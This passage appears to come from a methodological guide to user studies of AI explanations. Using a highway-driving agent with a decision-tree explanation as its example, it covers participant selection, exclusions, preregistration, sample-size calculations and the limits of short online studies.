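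Separate groups are the better choice for the tree, which explains the whole policy. The researcher should assign people to groups at random after the screening. It also helps to ask everyone a few questions before showing any explanation, and to adjust for those scores in the analysis. This recovers part of the advantage of the within-subjects design, and it cuts the number of people needed by about a quarter if the early and later scores correlate at 0.5.

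### Which situations to test

On a real motorway, the highway car usually has no vehicle close ahead, and its rule is then to speed up. A random sample of its driving would contain little else, so nearly everyone would score well. If the interesting moments are picked by hand instead, a researcher who has worked on the tree for months knows where it is most useful and may choose those situations unintentionally.

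Researchers can have a program draw situations at random, with equal numbers for each action the car takes, and fix the list before anyone sees a result. Towers and colleagues drew five situations from each of their four agents and paired each of these 20 situations with every agent's explanation, which gave 80 questions. Each question appeared equally often across participants.

The explanation must also be able to affect participants' answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that people who can work out the answer themselves don't need an explanation. In its study, anyone who claimed to know the answer already had to give it before seeing the AI's. Everyone also judged the same four problems, so differences in difficulty couldn't explain differences between groups. But with so few problems, even a thousand participants would give a precise result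 only for those four and little evidence about any others.

For the highway study, a small trial without explanations would show which situations everybody gets right anyway. Dropping those situations makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes the tree look more useful than it would be on an ordinary journey, so the researchers should report how common the remaining situations are.

### Teaching the format and checking that people paid attention

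If participants have never seen a decision tree, testing their understanding of one partly measures whether they can work out how to read it. Some studies therefore train participants first. Fouilhé and colleagues showed people a 90-second video about their planning tool, then gave them ten minutes to practise on a simpler problem. *CausalXRL* taught its eight participants the game and the basics of causality, and let them continue only if they answered every quiz question correctly within three attempts. All of them passed on the first attempt.

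The instructions shouldn't suggest the desired response. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants first did a task that prepared them to think about how usable and transparent the agent's explanations were. People who have just been thinking about transparency may rate it differently from people who haven't. Participants also saw the right answer and their running score after every question. This feedback keeps people interested, but it also teaches them about the agent, so their later answers don't reflect the explanation alone.

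Excluding people who fail a check can create a difference between groups where there was none. Suppose the tree has no effect and both groups would average 56%. Only the people with the tree take a quiz on how to read it. One fifth of them fail, and those people would have averaged 40% in the study. Once they are excluded, the rest average 60%, and the tree appears to add four points. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same quiz before assigning them to groups, or by keeping everyone in the main analysis.

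Fouilhé and colleagues kept only people who had finished the study, found at least one feasible plan and used the explanations at least once. They applied these rules to both groups, but anyone who gave up on an interface was still left out of its average. Publishing the results with and without these people would show whether excluding them changed the findings.

Attention checks are less risky if they are unrelated to the explanation. A typical one is an instruction to choose "strongly disagree", which catches people who aren't reading.

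### Pilots and plans

A pilot is a trial run with a few people. It usually reveals something the researcher didn't expect, such as the overload that constant messages caused in Fernandes and Sardinha's cooking game. Pilot participants shouldn't count towards the final results, because the study changed in response to them.

After the pilot, the researcher should register the analysis by putting a dated plan in a public archive before collecting data for the main study. The plan should name the main measure, the comparisons, the reasons for excluding people and the number of participants. Without a plan, the researcher has too many ways to find a significant result. Comparing three kinds of explanation with no explanation on four measures, for example, takes twelve tests. If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5%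 threshold is about 46%. Adding participants until a result becomes significant also makes false positives more likely.

Researchers who register a plan can still explore their data. Several of the more interesting findings described earlier, such as Anderson and colleagues' comparison of individual decisions, came from exploration. But an exploratory finding needs a new study to confirm it, and a registered plan lets readers see which findings are exploratory.

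### How many people

Of the 220 papers that Peters and Carman reviewed, 88% gave no reason for their sample size. The usual way to choose one starts from two conventions. The first is a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there isn't one. The second is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For two equal groups and a test that allows for a difference in either direction,

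n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the difference between the group averages, expressed in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary.

With 31 people per group, about the size of the groups in the strategy-game experiment, d is 0.71. If scores on a 20-question test have a standard deviation of 3, the explanation has to raise the average score by just over two right answers before the study can be expected to detect the difference. An effect this large would put the average person with the explanation ahead of about three-quarters of the people without one. In the cooking game, with groups of 14 and 24 people, the difference would have to be over 0.9 standard deviations.

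If the real effect is half as large, 0.35 standard deviations, a study with 31 people per group would miss it almost three times out of four. When the study did find the effect, it would exaggerate its size, because no difference smaller than about 0.5 standard deviations can reach significance with so few people. There is therefore good reason to expect some striking results from small studies to shrink when someone repeats them. Detecting an effect of 0.35 reliably would take about 128 people per group.

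For the highway study, the score is a percentage of right answers. If each person answers one question and the two groups' true accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 60% from 75% then takes about 150 people per group. One right or wrong answer says little about a person, so it is more efficient to ask several questions. But four answers from one person are worth less than four answers from different people, because someone who is good at the task tends to get all of them right. If each of k people gives m answers, and answers from the same person correlate at ρ, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

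k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 people, four answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 answers are worth 250. More questions help less and less:

| People | Questions each | Answers | Worth (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 250 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 333 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 417 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 500 |

The Ms. Pacman experiment had this form. With the video, nine people got none right and eleven got all four. If each person's answers had been independent, about five would have got none right and about eight all four. The spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.12 between answers from the same person, so the 400 answers carried about as much information as 290 independent ones. The correction is modest here, but without it some chance differences will appear significant.

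With a correlation of 0.2 and four questions per person, a study needs 60 people per group to distinguish 60% from 75%. The highway study has four groups (none, placebo, sentences and tree), so it needs 240 people, or around 270 to allow for exclusions. Towers and colleagues paid each participant £5 for a 14-minute survey. At that rate, 270 participants would cost about £1,350, before the recruitment site's fees.

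That is enough to compare the tree with no explanation, but possibly not to compare it with the sentences. Two formats with the same content may differ by only a few points, and telling 70% from 75% would take about 500 people per group, even with four questions each. The driving study by Tambwekar and Gombolay found a much larger gap between the tree and simplified text, which would take far fewer people to replicate. But a researcher testing whether format matters shouldn't choose a sample size that assumes a gap that large.

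A small study that finds no difference therefore can't show that two formats are equally good. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visuals, rules and ordinary language with 213 people. People trusted the system more with an explanation than without one, and trust didn't differ significantly between the three formats (p = .26). If the groups were equal in size, the study could easily have missed a difference between two formats of less than about half a standard deviation. The title is also broader than the evidence, since this result concerns trust and not understanding. Explanations didn't consistently improve ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was.

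Broad claims like this are common. Peters and Carman found that 68% of papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and there was no clear sign that these papers had larger samples. One of their examples is "human users tend to favor explanations about policy rather than about single actions". They recommend writing in the past tense about the people who took part instead.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

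An explanation can help in some situations and do harm in others. Suppose the highway car acts as a typical driver would in eight of twelve test situations but not in the other four, where, for instance, it stays in the left-hand lane after overtaking.

| | Car acts like a typical driver (8) | Car acts differently (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 30% | 63% |
| Tree | 70% | 50% | 63% |

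The averages are identical because the tree has two opposite effects, which a comparison of averages alone would miss. People with the tree rely less on their own driving sense, so they miss some easy questions but get some hard ones right. The hard ones probably matter more to a passenger, who needs no help when the car behaves as expected. With a different mix of situations, the same tree would look helpful or harmful on average.

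Researchers should sort the situations into kinds before collecting data, because they can divide almost any set of results afterwards in a way that shows a pattern. Each kind also needs enough situations and answers of its own.

### What people say in their own words

The table above doesn't show why this happened. People may have stopped using common sense or misread one branch of the tree. Asking them is the quickest way to find out, but researchers rarely do so at length. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, and only two were interviews.

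Free-text answers are an easy substitute. Towers and colleagues learned that their participants were confused from an optional comment box, and no accuracy score could have revealed this. In the highway study, one question after the test, such as "How did you decide what the car would do?", would show who followed the tree and who ignored it.

Interviews let the researcher follow up an odd answer, and they can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. They need fewer people than an experiment, but the number should still be justified. A common rule is to continue until new interviews bring no new ideas. None of the 27 purely qualitative papers in Peters and Carman's review justified its sample size. Interviews should come after the test, because asking people to think aloud during it makes them pay more attention to the explanation than they otherwise would, as Buçinca and colleagues found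 in a study using pictures of meals.

### What a short online study can't test

Even a well-designed version of the highway study would last about 15 minutes, while most passengers will use a car for years. Decision trees are hard to read at first, and Milani, Topin and colleagues noted in the 2022 version of their survey that such formats make sense when the long-term benefit outweighs the effort of learning to read them. A single session measures that effort but little of the benefit. Formats that are interesting at first but become tiresome with repeated use may also score too well. To measure these longer-term effects, researchers would need to give people the explanation for several weeks and test them again at the end.

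The stakes also differ. A small bonus, like the one in Fouilhé and colleagues' planning task, motivates participants without frightening them, whereas a passenger who thinks the car is about to hit a van may not look at the screen at all. Gyevnar and Towers consider small artificial worlds a necessary first step and want the field to move on to settings closer to real use. A driving simulator with a moving seat would be closer, and would at least let researchers test whether people can use the tree under time pressure.

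Older people and people with less schooling are largely missing from these studies. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which also recruited through university mailing lists, the average ages in the two studies were about 23 and 24. Towers and colleagues accepted only people who had finished secondary school. Yet an 80-year-old who can no longer drive has more reason than most to use an automated car. Small print, coloured shading and quick video clips could cause problems for that passenger that a study of students would not reveal.

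Language is another gap. Towers and colleagues required English as a first language, and Boggess and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues required fluent English. Eiband and colleagues' app was an exception because it was in German. A heat map may need little translation, but text has to be translated. "If the left lane is not clear and the right lane is not clear" is already awkward in English, and a template that produces readable sentences in one language may produce bad ones in another. In countries that drive on the left, the rules would also have to change, and people would expect a sensible car to behave differently.
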